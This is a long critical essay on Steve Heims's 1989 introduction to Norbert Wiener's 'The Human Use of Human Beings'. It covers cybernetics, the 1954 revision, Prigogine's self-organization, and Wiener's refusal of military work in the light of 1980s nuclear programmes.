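# Steve J. Heims's introduction to Norbert Wiener's "The Human Use of Human Beings" (1989)

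## Wiener's book, Steve Heims and the 1989 reissue

In October 1988 Steve J. Heims, a physicist turned historian of science, finished a thirteen-page introduction to a British reissue of Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book about communication, automatic machines and society. Heims concluded that Wiener's comments on technology had been "on the whole prophetic". He also corrected Wiener, noting that physicists had since found that order arises on its own more readily than Wiener supposed, and that Wiener had neglected what it is like to be a person. The London firm Free Association Books published the reissue in 1989, using the text of Wiener's second edition of 1954, which differs a good deal from the first.

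### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy. His father Leo, who taught Slavic languages at Harvard, schooled him at home for several years, and he finished college at fourteen. He took a Harvard doctorate in 1913, at eighteen (the biographical note in the reissue gives his age as nineteen), studied under Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy at Cambridge, and from 1919 taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he spent the rest of his career. During the Second World War he worked on a mathematical theory of prediction meant to improve anti-aircraft fire, since a gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. After the war he refused further military work and turned to biology with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. His technical book *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, and *The Human Use of Human Beings* followed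 as the version for people who could not read the mathematics.

Cybernetics is the general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener coined the word from the Greek for "steersman". He put control and communication together because controlling anything requires both giving an order and finding out whether the other party understood and obeyed it.

A household thermostat illustrates most of the idea. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it compares that setting with a thermometer's reading of the room. At 18 degrees it switches the boiler on, and when the room reaches 20 it switches the boiler off. The reading is a message, and its return to the device that runs the boiler is feedback. Engineers call this feedback negative because the response reduces the difference between the reading and the setting. If the switch were wired backwards, the feedback would be positive,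 because a hotter room would make the boiler run longer.

Wiener defined feedback as controlling a machine by its actual performance instead of its expected performance. His example was a lift. If the outer door opens merely because someone has sent the lift to that floor, sooner or later a passenger will step into an empty shaft, so the lock has to depend on the lift actually being there. Feedback can also be too strong. Wiener describes a gun that swings sluggishly in cold weather because its grease has stiffened. A mechanism measures how far the gun lags behind its orders and gives it an extra push. If the push is too hard, the gun swings past its mark, comes back too far the other way, and may keep oscillating more and more widely.

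Wiener also measured the information in a message, as the negative logarithm of the message's probability, *I* = −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, a message with a probability of one half carries one bit, and a message with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. If a thermometer has read 20 degrees every minute for a month, another reading of 20 degrees adds almost no information. Wiener remarks that clichés are less illuminating than great poems.

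Entropy is a physical measure of disorder, and in an isolated system it never decreases. If the boiler is off in January, a house cools towards the temperature of the street, and the difference in temperature does not return by itself. The heating system can maintain that difference only by burning fuel, which creates more disorder overall than it prevents indoors. Wiener likewise saw living things and feedback machines as local "enclaves" of order in a universe that is running down. Because he treated information as the negative of entropy, he could describe a garbled telegram and a cooling house as examples of the same tendency. He concedes in a footnote that some people already doubted whether entropy and biological disorganization are the same thing, but he puts off answering them.

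### The argument of the book

Wiener applied these ideas to society. He thought that understanding a society requires studying its messages and its means of carrying them, and that a growing share of those messages would pass between people and machines, or between machines. He wanted communication to run both ways. In the American War of Independence, he writes, orders for two British armies to meet at Saratoga never left England because of carelessness, and General Burgoyne met disaster there. Reports coming back would have exposed the mistake. Wiener thought the heads of governments, universities and corporations ran the same risk whenever they only sent orders down, because they might base a policy on a false picture of facts that their subordinates knew.

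Wiener then turns to the fascist ideal, which he describes as a state modelled on the ant colony, where each person is assigned a function from birth. He answers it with several pages on insect anatomy. An insect's outer skeleton cannot grow, so the animal has to moult, and metamorphosis rebuilds its body so drastically that little memory can survive. Insects also breathe by diffusion through fine tubes, and because diffusion time rises with the square of a tube's length, they stay small. A small body has no room for a large nervous system, so the ant learns very little and has to rely on built-in behaviour. A human being may spend almost half a lifetime learning, and Wiener says that a person confined to one repeated task "will not even be a good ant".

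The anatomy shows that people can learn and ants mostly cannot, and few fascists would have denied this. Wiener's further claim that people *ought* to live in a way that uses this capacity comes from his own values. He also argues, on practical grounds, that a society with fixed functions throws away most of its means of adapting to whatever happens next.

Wiener thought machines could either improve or worsen the lives of workers. Steam engines took over the pumping of mines, which slaves had done in the silver mines of New Spain, and Wiener counts this as a great humanitarian advance. In the textile mills, however, steam power worsened the already bad condition of spinners and weavers. He expected the automatic machines of his own time to take over routine judgment much as steam engines had taken over physical labor. They could free people from drudgery, or the people in charge could go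 on treating workers as machine parts, in jobs that use a small fraction of their abilities. According to the publisher's description on Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener* page, many people took Wiener for an advocate of automating human life, but his discussion of the ants seems to contradict that reading.

### Heims and his publisher

Heims came to Wiener through physics. According to the note in the reissue, he had a doctorate in physics from Stanford and a research career in statistical mechanics, which explains heat and disorder by the average behaviour of enormous numbers of particles. Wiener took his idea of entropy from this field. The reference entry *Heims, Steve J(oshua)* adds that he was born in Germany in 1926, did volunteer work in Mexico for the Friends' Service Committee, and worked as a research scientist in aeronautics from 1955 to 1958. He then held physics posts at Brandeis and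 Wayne State, and by 1970 he was a visiting professor of the history and philosophy of science at Boston University.

Heims's 547-page double biography, *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener*, came out in 1980, and the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society published a review of it, *Book Review* (1983). It mainly contrasts the two mathematicians, who took opposite views of nuclear weapons and the Cold War. When Heims wrote the introduction, he was working on a study of American social science in the decade after the Second World War. That study appears to have become *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), about the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where Wiener and von Neumann argued with anthropologists, psychiatrists and brain researchers. Heims met and talked with many of the participants, according to the publisher's description, reproduced in *Steve Joshua Heims* (dusan, 2017). In 1993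 he introduced another book by Wiener, *Invention*, which Wiener had drafted in 1954 and then abandoned.

Heims wrote the introduction as an admirer of Wiener, not a neutral judge. He had already written a long book about him, and he called the reissue "cause for rejoicing". He also knew physics well enough to see where it had changed since Wiener wrote.

Free Association Books, which published the reissue, grew out of a circle of radical critics of science around Robert M. Young, a Texan who had taught the history of biology at Cambridge and later qualified as a psychotherapist. Young's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the firm's managing and editorial director from 1984 to 1993, so he was in charge when the Wiener volume appeared. The firm's name was a pun with a political aim. His colleague Levidow (2020) explains in *Let's move on* that it joined Freud's method, in which the patient says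 whatever comes to mind, to Marx's description of communism as a free association of producers. The title page of the reissue quotes the *Communist Manifesto* on an association in which "the free development of each" is the condition for the free development of all. The quotation sits directly above the firm's name, so it is probably a house motto rather than an epigraph chosen for Wiener.

Young (2011), in *Free Associations*, recalls that he and Levidow founded the firm to spread radical writing on psychoanalysis, culture, science and technology. That purpose, along with the firm's name and motto, suggests that they expected to sell the book to people on the British left who already doubted that technology is politically neutral. Heims's text would have suited such readers. He asks who benefits from a new machine, recommends the historian David Noble's account of automation in the machine-tool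 industry, and raises the conflict between corporate decisions and the public interest. The blurb is aimed at a wider audience and calls the book "one of the fundamental documents of our time".

Wiener was an odd fit for the list. He joined no political group, and he named the Communist Party alongside the Catholic Church as a threat to freedom of opinion. A deeper difference was that Young's circle, as Levidow recalls, had dropped the distinction between the use and abuse of science as banal. They held that capitalist relations shape a technology during its design, well before anyone uses or misuses it. Wiener's title relies on that distinction. A reader from the circle could have welcomed him as an ally and still thought that his criticism should have started with how technology is designed.

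### The order of the introduction

Heims opens with Wiener's former teacher Hardy, who in 1940 called mathematics a "harmless and innocent occupation", and with Wiener's retort that an effective mathematician is as dangerous as a potential armourer. He then discusses the scientist's responsibility and assesses Wiener's foresight. He amends Wiener's philosophy of struggle against disorder with the work of Ilya Prigogine, whose group in Belgium argued that systems far from equilibrium can spontaneously form complex, stable patterns. He next covers Wiener's independence from government and corporate money, the book's origin in *Cybernetics*, and the changes between its two editions. The later pages discuss the machine as a model of the mind, the effects of automation on people, military computing, and the influence of cybernetics on psychology and the social sciences. Heims ends by placing Wiener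 with Lewis Mumford, an earlier critic of technology, among the few pioneers of writing about machines as a political subject. An appendix reprints Wiener's 1947 open letter to a missile researcher and the closing passages of the first edition.

### How prophetic was Wiener?

Heims uses the word "prophetic" on the second page, before discussing any particular technology, and gives two reasons for it. First, Wiener had predicted a "communication revolution", with the message as its central notion, and the revolution had come. Second, Wiener's subject, the relation between technology and society, had become respectable enough that leading universities had departments with names like "science, technology and society".

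Wiener's own measure of information is a decent test of a forecast, which deserves more credit the less probable it seemed beforehand and must be definite enough to fail. Wiener did well on the general direction of change. In the early 1950s, when there were few electronic computers, he told ordinary readers that messages between machines would play an ever larger part in society and that automatic machinery would take over clerical as well as manual work. By 1988 these ideas were widely accepted. But Wiener was forecasting as an insider. He had helped to build the theory, he credits Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver with sharing its first ideas, and by his own account he told the engineer Vannevar Bush as early as 1940 that the automatic factory was on the horizon.

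Wiener's more specific predictions were less accurate. He expected vacuum tubes to become standard in control apparatus, but transistors replaced them. He did not expect machines that replace human judgment to reach the corner grocery or garage, because a small business could not afford the capital cost. By the time Heims wrote, the microprocessor had made computers affordable for shopkeepers. Heims mentions neither error. The second hardly weakens Heims's case, since Wiener was underestimating how far his own revolution would spread.

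The case is limited because predicting the spread of machines is different from warning about it. Someone could accept everything Wiener foresaw about communication and still think that it did the world only good. Wiener feared the concentration of power, and in 1947 he wrote that he had only "a very slight hope" that the better understanding offered by the new science would outweigh its contribution to that concentration. Calling this fear prophetic requires evidence about who gained power and who lost it, which Heims introduces only later, when he discusses factories and nuclear planning.

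The university departments are even weaker evidence. They support the other half of Heims's sentence, that Wiener was "ahead of his time", because he was asking questions in 1950 that many scholars took up decades later. But they don't show that he answered the questions correctly, and people in such departments disagree about the answers. Nor do they show that anyone got the questions from him. Young traces the radical journals of his own generation, including the one his circle edited, to the reaction against the Vietnam War.

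Respectability may also have weakened the radical science movement's ideas. Levidow quotes the historian Gary Werskey's judgment that some of them entered the academic mainstream "stripped of their theoretical moorings and political critique". Wiener had resigned from the National Academy of Sciences because he feared membership would corrupt his independence, and he might not have seen a university department as an honor.

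## What the 1954 revision changed, and how Heims judged it

Most people who know *The Human Use of Human Beings* know its second edition, which is much gentler about the United States than the first. Mark Stahlman, posting as Newmedia (2006) in *cybernetics and the Internet*, calls the two editions "practically different books" and says that translators into a dozen or more languages used the later one. Monoskop lists a French version from 1952, so at least one translator did not. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review of a history of cybernetics in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the second edition "heavily revised".

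Heims sees less difference between the two editions than Stahlman does. He says that several chapters are essentially the same in both and that the writing in the second is a bit tighter. His account is the better guide because he also names the passages that were cut, which Stahlman doesn't. The book shrank from 241 pages to 199, but the page counts are only roughly comparable because the second edition was a small paperback.

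### Two statements of purpose

In the first edition, Wiener said he wanted to explain what machines could do in fields that people had thought purely human, and to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation" of those possibilities. He attacked organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. He called this an ideal of many fascists and of "Strong Men in Business, and Government", and he devoted the book to "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings".

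The preface to the second edition gives the book a different subject, "the impact of the Gibbsian point of view on modern life". Willard Gibbs (1839–1903) was an American physicist and one of the founders of statistical mechanics. In Newton's physics, as Wiener describes it, the whole future depends strictly on the whole past. Because nobody can measure every molecule in a room, Gibbs considered all the arrangements that fit what an observer does know, such as the temperature and pressure, and asked how probable each kind of arrangement is. In nearly all of them the air is spread evenly, so the air in a room never gathers in one corner. Wiener took from this a general outlook in which chance is a real part of the world and order is improbable.

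Heims calls the new framework "more philosophical and less political" and thinks it gave the book a longer life, but he misses the "bluntness and pungency" of the original. Wiener kept some of the protest, including the attack on the fascist ant-state and the warnings about automatic factories, but he no longer opened by announcing that the whole book was a protest.

The chapter "Progress and Entropy" lost the most material. The 1950 version had a more detailed history of inventions and a review of progress in medicine. It also discussed the depletion of natural resources and American dependence on other countries for oil, copper and tin. Wiener thought an energy crisis was possible unless new inventions prevented it. He also warned that synthetic foods might contain minute quantities of carcinogens.

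Heims describes these deleted passages as "peripheral to the main line of argument", which is fair as a comment on structure. But he has just called Wiener prophetic, so it is strange that he doesn't use their forecast of an energy crisis as evidence. That forecast is far easier to check than one of a "communication revolution", and Americans did queue for petrol after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Wiener deserves only some credit for it, because the United States had already become a net importer of oil in the late 1940s.

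In the revision, Wiener also added comments on the work of Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who had built a machine that searched for a new stable state whenever someone disturbed it. According to Heims, Wiener had come across Ashby's work only in the early 1950s.

### The ending of 1950

The last two pages of the first edition, which Heims restored in his appendix, are much angrier than anything in his summary of the book.

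Wiener begins with freedom of opinion, which he thinks the Catholic Church and the Communist Party are crushing between them. He says the United States is developing a third rigidity, which uses the methods of both but lacks their fervour. In his account, conservatives want to make American capitalism and "the fifth freedom of the businessman" supreme throughout the world. (President Roosevelt had named four freedoms in 1941, and defenders of free enterprise liked to add theirs as a fifth.) Generals and "merchant princes" have studied Russian propaganda and liked it, and they have found a worthy counterpart to the Soviet secret police in the FBI as a political censor. Wiener calls the loyalty oaths for teachers and the investigations by congressional committees a new inquisition.

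He objects partly because the inquisitors believe in nothing. He writes that such weapons are distasteful to humanity and that only an overwhelming faith could make them even tolerable, whereas Americans offer just a hatred of Communism: "Ourselves without faith, we presume to punish heresy." The line is good, but the argument is rather bad, because a teacher who loses a job for refusing an oath is no better off if the committee is sincere, and sincere persecutors may well be harder to stop.

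Wiener is more convincing when he separates the ends of Communism from its means. He says that its insistence on the dignity and rights of the worker deserves respect, and that its chief evil lies in its ruthless techniques. He complains that American leaders have copied the ruthlessness and ignored the principle. He blames the American worship of "know-how" (skill in getting things done) over "know-what" (judgment about what to do), which ties his complaint to the rest of the book. He ends by hoping that the country can still turn back.

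In the second edition, Wiener still compares the Church, the Party, and the American government's Cold War activities. But Heims finds little criticism of America left beyond one brief, pointed reference to McCarthyism.

### Why the book changed

Heims attributes the milder tone to the politics of 1954. That spring the US Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on whether J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the first atomic bombs, could keep his security clearance. Oppenheimer had urged delaying the hydrogen bomb so that the government could try again to negotiate with the Soviet Union, and officials ended up labelling him a security risk. Heims writes that it is not surprising, in that atmosphere, that a publisher would prefer a focus other than capitalist exploitation of technology. He adds that Wiener was busy with a lecture tour to India, brain waves, artificial senses,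 quantum theory and the second volume of his autobiography. He thinks Wiener "did not concern himself a great deal" with revising an old book, although Wiener must have agreed to the changes.

The dates make the Oppenheimer part doubtful. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, but the public learned of it only on 13 April 1954, a day after the closed hearings began. A library record dates Wiener's Doubleday paperback to 1954 but gives no month. Publishers need months to edit, set and print a book, so if this one came out by the summer, the editing was probably over before anyone at Doubleday had heard of the hearings. The hearings could have influenced the editing only if the book came out late in the year.

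The rest of Heims's explanation doesn't depend on Oppenheimer. Senator Joseph McCarthy had been accusing people of Communism since February 1950, and four years of that could easily have made a publisher nervous. But Heims cites no letter, contract or editor's note, and says only that such a preference on the publisher's part would be unsurprising. The cuts also fit this explanation poorly, because a frightened publisher would have removed the reference to McCarthyism and had little reason to remove a paragraph about tin. Perhaps Doubleday wanted a short book for a cheap paperback, and someone cut the digressions first. That would explain why the tin paragraph was cut, though nobody has documented it either.

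Heims is least convincing when he says that Wiener took little part in the revision. The 1954 paperback carried a statement that Wiener had rewritten the text. Such a statement helps sell a new edition, so it proves little by itself, but the contents support it. The new preface moves from Gibbs's probabilities to St Augustine's idea of evil, and it is hard to imagine a Doubleday editor writing that. The pages on Ashby also needed someone who followed the field. Wiener seems to have revised the ideas himself, though he may have let others make the cuts.

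Stahlman agrees that Wiener rewrote the book, but gives a much darker reason. By his account, Wiener thought between 1948 and 1952 that he could warn people where technology was taking them. He gave scores of speeches, wrote for the popular press and corresponded with Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, about what robots would do to labor. Then he "stopped cold". Stahlman concludes that Wiener rewrote the book and withdrew from cybernetics because he had decided it was too late and no longer saw anyone to talk to.

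Stahlman had some access to the story. He calls Wiener his "godfather", Stahlman's father was a protégé of one of Wiener's close collaborators, and Stahlman had interviewed people who knew Wiener. But he says this is his own conclusion, and he quotes no document in which Wiener gives such a reason.

Wiener kept warning the public about machines, which counts heavily against the idea that he believed he had no audience left. A passage about Wiener that Schultz (1999) posted to the same mailing list describes a 1954 talk to physicians in which he cautioned that humans must not let machines become their masters. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that machines may act so fast that human criticism comes too late to help. In a preface added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of "have risen well above the horizon". He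 may still have been discouraged in 1954. Discouragement would fit a book with less protest and more about living with inevitable loss, but so would an ordinary wish to write about something else.

### Enclaves of order

The new theme has a moral side, which Heims illustrates with a long quotation from Wiener. He gives no reference, but it comes from *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), the volume of autobiography Wiener was working on at about the time of the revision. Wiener writes that people are "swimming upstream against a great torrent of disorganization", which ends in heat death, when all temperature differences have disappeared and nothing more can happen. He thinks our main obligation is to set up "arbitrary enclaves of order and system". These will not last, but he considers having existed at all the greatest victory possible. He calls the attempt to build them an "insolence against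 the gods" and finds both tragedy and glory in it.

Wiener says that heat death has a counterpart in the ethics of Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish religious thinker, because Kierkegaard showed that we live in a chaotic moral universe. Heims therefore places Wiener's personal philosophy with existentialism, the tradition that starts from the individual who has to choose how to live without proof that the choice is right. The link to Kierkegaard is real but loose, because Kierkegaard's individual chooses before God, and he would not have described faith as an arbitrary enclave. Wiener's defiance without hope of lasting success is closer to Albert Camus, who in 1942 made a hero of Sisyphus, the man condemned to push a boulder uphill forever.

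Heims notices the word "arbitrary," which matters because physics describes the torrent but doesn't determine what Wiener should build against it. A string quartet and a well-run prison are both pockets of order, so he would have to choose between them on other grounds.

### What Heims took from Prigogine

Heims thinks that this picture makes order look too difficult. He cites *Self-Organization in Nonequilibrium Systems* (1977) by Grégoire Nicolis and Ilya Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that year. The physics starts from a balance sheet for any system that exchanges heat or matter with its surroundings:

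Δ*S* = Δ*S*(exchanged) + Δ*S*(produced)

Here Δ*S* is the change in the system's entropy. The exchanged part crosses the system's boundary and can be positive or negative. The produced part comes from friction, heat conduction and chemical reactions inside the system, and the second law of thermodynamics says it can never be negative. An isolated system exchanges nothing, so its entropy cannot fall. An open system can become more orderly if it exports more entropy than the total it takes in and produces.

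Heat that crosses a boundary carries entropy equal to the heat divided by the absolute temperature at the boundary. Suppose 100 joules enter a system at 310 K (about 37 °C) and 100 joules leave it at 300 K (about 27 °C). The heat brings in 100/310 = 0.3226 joules per kelvin (J/K) of entropy and takes out 100/300 = 0.3333 J/K. The system's energy is unchanged, but it has exported a net 0.011 J/K of entropy. If the processes inside it produce 0.008 J/K, its entropy falls by about 0.003 J/K. The surroundings gain 0.011 J/K, so total entropy still rises by 0.008 J/K, as the second law requires.

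Exporting entropy makes order possible but doesn't produce it by itself. A steel bar with one end at 310 K and the other at 300 K exports the same 0.011 J/K of entropy for every 100 joules that pass through it, yet no pattern forms in it. A pattern also needs an instability, which turns a small accidental movement into a large regular one.

A thin layer of oil between two horizontal plates shows how this happens when someone heats the lower plate. If the plates differ only slightly in temperature, heat seeps up through the oil and the oil stays still. The warm oil at the bottom is lighter than the oil above it, so a blob that happens to drift upward gets a push. But the oil's viscosity slows the blob, and it loses its extra heat before it gets far. Physicists compare the push with the damping in a single quantity, the Rayleigh number:

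Ra = *g*α(Δ*T*)*d*³ / νκ

In this formula, *g* is gravity, α is how much the liquid expands when it warms, Δ*T* is the temperature difference and *d* is the depth of the layer. In the denominator, ν is the viscosity and κ is how fast heat spreads. Between two solid plates, the oil starts to move when Ra passes about 1,700. Because the depth is cubed, a layer twice as deep needs an eighth of the temperature difference.

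Past that threshold the blob rises faster than it can cool. Warm oil follows it up, cooler oil sinks to take its place, and the motion grows until the whole layer forms regular rolls or cells, each roughly as wide as the layer is deep. Enormous numbers of molecules move together without anyone arranging them. When the heating stops, the pattern soon disappears.

Heims aptly compares this mechanism with positive feedback, which Wiener "tended to see as only disruptive and destructive". The first small movement feeds its own growth, but the circulating oil limits that growth by evening out the temperature differences that drive it. Heims also points out that Gibbs's equilibrium does not depend on how a system started, whereas a stable pattern far from equilibrium can. In the oil, neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions, and a tiny disturbance at the start can decide which of them turn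 clockwise.

He is less careful about the conditions when he writes that systems which start far from equilibrium, or which fluctuate, "may not return to equilibrium at all". That is true only while energy or matter keeps flowing through them. Once sealed off from its surroundings, the oil will eventually stop moving and settle at one temperature, however fast it was moving at the start.

Heims also overstates how much of this was new. He says physicists in Wiener's day assumed that order needed something like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who sorts fast molecules from slow ones. But Henri Bénard had described convection cells in 1900, and Lord Rayleigh worked out a theory of them in 1916. Erwin Schrödinger explained in *What Is Life?* (1944) that organisms keep their order by exporting entropy. Prigogine's group added a general theory of how such patterns arise far from equilibrium,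 and argued that they are common in chemistry and biology.

### From physics to co-operation

Heims then suggests that if order often forms by itself, the ethical emphasis could shift from a human fight against entropy to "a more co-operative endeavour" that to a considerable extent happens naturally. In his view, this echoes the objections that some feminists, neo-Taoists and ecologists have to Greek ideas of the heroic and the tragic.

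Heims is cautious about the idea. He says "suggests", calls the differences "yet to be explored", and presents the idea as an extension of Wiener's own analogy. Read that way, the argument has some force against Wiener, since someone who supports an attitude to life with the physics of 1900 ought to reconsider it when the physics improves. But this works only if the physics supported the attitude to begin with, and it didn't. Two people who agree that everything runs down may still disagree about whether we should build or go to the beach, and the discovery that oil forms cells doesn't settle that.

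Knowing the science can help people choose a better method. A forester who thinks that order comes only from effort may replant a burned hillside in rows, while one who knows that the forest can regrow may fence off the deer and wait. Both want the forest back, but the second knows better how to get it. Heims's advice to collaborate with natural processes is sensible in cases like this, where people already want the order that would form.

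They often don't, since hurricanes are self-organizing too. A believer in free markets could also take the phrase about order arising "of its own accord" as a reason to leave business alone. Wiener would have hated that, because in *Cybernetics* he had called it simple-minded to think that free competition regulates itself.

Wiener also allowed for more natural order than Heims's correction implies. In the 1954 preface he says that the enclaves where life finds its home have "a limited and temporary tendency for organization to increase". Later in the book he compares people to whirlpools in a river. A whirlpool is an almost perfect example of what Prigogine studied, a stable shape that exists only because water keeps running through it. Heims instead chose the swimmer in the autobiography, who struggles against the current, to represent Wiener's philosophy, and this made the gap between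 Wiener and Prigogine look wider than it was.

Wiener's preface separates two ideas of evil, the active malice that the Manichaeans believed in and the mere incompleteness that St Augustine described. It treats disorder as evil in Augustine's sense, so Wiener's enemy is not quite an enemy. Heims grants much of this when he says that Wiener had moved far from the nineteenth-century ideal of conquering nature.

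Prigogine's results don't change the tragic part. The sun will eventually burn out, and the patterns that depend on its light will end too. They may form more easily than Wiener's image of the swimmer suggests, but they are just as temporary, and people still have to decide which of them to help. Wiener wanted no part in the arms race, for example. It can hold a stable pattern for decades, and it also grows by positive feedback, since each side's missiles give the other a reason to build more.

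## Wiener's refusal of military work and the nuclear plans of the 1980s

In objecting to the arms race, Wiener was partly disagreeing with other mathematicians, Hardy in particular. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that a "real mathematician" therefore has a clear conscience. He needed the word "real" because he conceded in the same book that ballistics and aerodynamics serve war. He found them ugly and dull and refused to count them as real mathematics.

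Wiener called this attitude "pure escapism" and replied that electrical engineers were already using number theory. Heims adds that physicists were by then working towards an atomic bomb, which turns matter into energy as relativity allows. The example is a bit loose, since the bomb's designers relied far more on measurements of how uranium splits than on Einstein's theory. Heims could have used a better example, the cipher that three MIT researchers built in 1977 on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Armies and shops now depend on ciphers that use the kind of mathematics Hardy loved.

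So Hardy was wrong, but knowing this doesn't help a mathematician decide what to do. Nobody in 1940 could have guessed which theorems would end up in ciphers, and a rule against publishing anything that might someday help an army would end mathematics. Wiener's case was easier because he knew exactly what his wartime work was for.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber, which would travel two kilometres in that time at 100 metres per second. A gunner who assumes the bomber will fly straight will miss if the pilot weaves.

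Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow therefore built a device that learned how a particular pilot weaved. The Harvard historian Peter Galison described the device to the editor Sina Najafi in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003). Radar followed the aircraft for some seconds, and the device used the statistical pattern of the aircraft's movements to estimate where it would be when the shell arrived. Wiener's mathematics weighted past positions to minimize the average squared error.

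A simplified case shows what the method can and can't do. Suppose a pilot typically strays 100 metres to either side of his average course, and the correlation between his sideways position now and his position α seconds later is e^(−α/5). If he is now at *x*, the best estimate of his later position is

*x* · e^(−α/5)

and the typical error is 100 · √(1 − e^(−2α/5)) metres. If he is 100 metres to the right, the estimate for one second later is 82 metres to the right, with a typical error of 57 metres. For 20 seconds later the estimate is 2 metres to the right, with a typical error of 100 metres. At that range the device might as well not have watched him.

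The real machine had the same trouble. It could not predict more than two seconds ahead, and data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another. Galison's 1994 article, which shares its main title with the interview, quotes the diary of an official who saw a demonstration in July 1942. In the passages that appear on Hypothesis (2022), the official calls the machine's behaviour at one second "positively uncanny", and a colleague threatens to saw through the table legs to look for hidden wires. However, according to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, the government considered the work insufficiently practical and so did not renew Wiener's contract.

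Heims mentions the purpose of this work but not its failure, which Wiener took hard. Wiener wrote that he still wished he had produced something "to kill a few of the enemy", so he was not a pacifist during the war.

### The letter of 1947

Hiroshima changed Wiener's mind about working for the military. In a private letter that Galison quotes, he described "an acute attack of conscience" and said he had considered giving up science, because he knew no way to publish without his inventions reaching the wrong hands. Then a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused in the open letter that Heims reprints, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published in January 1947.

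Wiener begins with the custom that scholars send information to anyone who seriously asks for it, which he is about to break. He says the atomic bombings had shown that supplying information is not necessarily innocent, so a scientist has to consider who is asking. He does not want the armed forces to decide this for him. Wartime secrecy had kept scientists from talking even to others on the same project, and he thought that continuing it in peacetime would lead to their "total irresponsibility". He admits that he is censoring himself, but says he won't accept a censorship in which he has no part.

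Wiener argues that the scientists who built the atomic bomb ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He says that spreading information about a weapon makes its use practically certain. In his view, a guided missile can only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and it gives no protection to civilians at home. He does not want to take part in bombing or poisoning defenceless people, so he has to be careful about whom he helps.

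The moral argument is sound, but the claims about weapons are much too strong. Guided missiles can shoot down bombers, which is what Wiener had spent the war trying to do. Several governments learned how to build nuclear weapons after 1945, and none has used one in war since. A defender of missiles would credit deterrence, which Wiener doesn't consider. On the other hand, he calls the guided missile a "still imperfect supplement to the atom bomb", ten years before the Soviet Union tested a missile that could carry one between continents. This is one of the best forecasts in the volume, and Heims reprints it without pointing it out.

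Wiener's refusal kept almost nothing secret. He concedes that the researcher can get the paper from the government and that his protest is only a matter of form. In 1949 he published his wartime theory of prediction as a book. If that was the paper he had refused to send, anyone could buy it two years later. The letter could still set an example, and Wiener says he is showing it to other scientists so that they can make their own decisions.

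Wiener was also less sure about withholding ideas than the letter suggests. In *Cybernetics*, written the same year, he says that nobody can suppress the new techniques, and that trying to would leave them to the most irresponsible engineers. He thought he and his colleagues could only inform the public and keep to fields far from war. In that context, he expressed a "very slight hope" that the new science would do more good than harm. Heims quotes that sentence but omits a parenthesis in which Wiener says that power always ends up "in the hands of the most unscrupulous". The parenthesis makes his pessimism look less like a forecast about computers than a general belief about power, which would be hard to refute with evidence.

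### Command systems for a long war

Heims thinks that Wiener and his fellow scientists and engineers had provided tools for the centralization of power. His main example is "C-cubed", or command, control and communication. In a nuclear war, leaders would learn of an attack from satellites and radars, choose a response, send orders to missile crews and submarines, and receive reports back. Heims says the Reagan government wanted to be able to destroy the Soviet system while its own survived, so that the United States would stay in command throughout a long war and win it.

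Heims puts the cost at "many billions of dollars" and gives no source. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a strategic arms programme of about $180 billion, including roughly $18 billion for command and communications. In 1982 newspapers reported on a leaked Pentagon document that required American forces to "prevail" even in a prolonged nuclear war. So Heims describes the plans fairly, although he leaves out that President Carter had already signed a similar directive in 1980.

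It is less clear that these systems centralized power. The president already had sole authority over American nuclear weapons. If an attack cut him off, the decision to fire might pass to officers scattered around the world, which few people would prefer. Communications that can survive an attack also give a president time to find out whether an alarm is false. If he expects to lose contact within minutes, he has a reason to fire at the first alarm. Some critics of nuclear war-fighting supported better command systems for this reason.

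Heims makes a stronger case about the other half of the plan. Soviet leaders have the same reason to fire early if American missiles threaten their command centres, and if the missiles destroy those centres, nobody is left in Moscow who can order a surrender.

### Star Wars and the scientists who refused

Heims also mentions the "Star Wars" programme, officially the Strategic Defense Initiative. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". A defence system would have to detect the missiles, predict their paths, aim weapons at them, observe whether each shot had worked and try again if it hadn't. This was the problem of Wiener's predictor on an enormous scale, with feedback in the last step. It was easier in one respect, because a missile coasts under gravity once its engines stop and doesn't weave like a pilot's plane. But the attacker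 could release decoys, and the defenders wouldn't know beforehand what they looked like.

The administration planned to spend about $26 billion on the programme from 1985 to 1989. Congress gave it less than it asked for, about $1.4 billion for 1985 and $2.7 billion for 1986. Some of the money went to MIT, Wiener's university. According to a May 1985 letter in the student newspaper, reported by Physics Today, the programme accounted for about 25% of research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

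Heims writes that some "principled scientists and engineers" had refused such work "in a Wienerian spirit". He doesn't say how many, but thousands of university scientists signed a pledge neither to seek nor to accept money from the programme, which they described as "ill conceived and dangerous", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society. By May 1986, Physics Today reported, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments. A newspaper article that October, quoted on a page about the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), reported that the organizers had counted nearly 7,000 signers, including almost 60% of the faculty in 20 leading physics departments. A rival committee in favour of the research had about 90 members, according to Sweet. But the programme wasn't short of applicants, since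 its 1985 recruiting drive had brought in some 3,000 inquiries.

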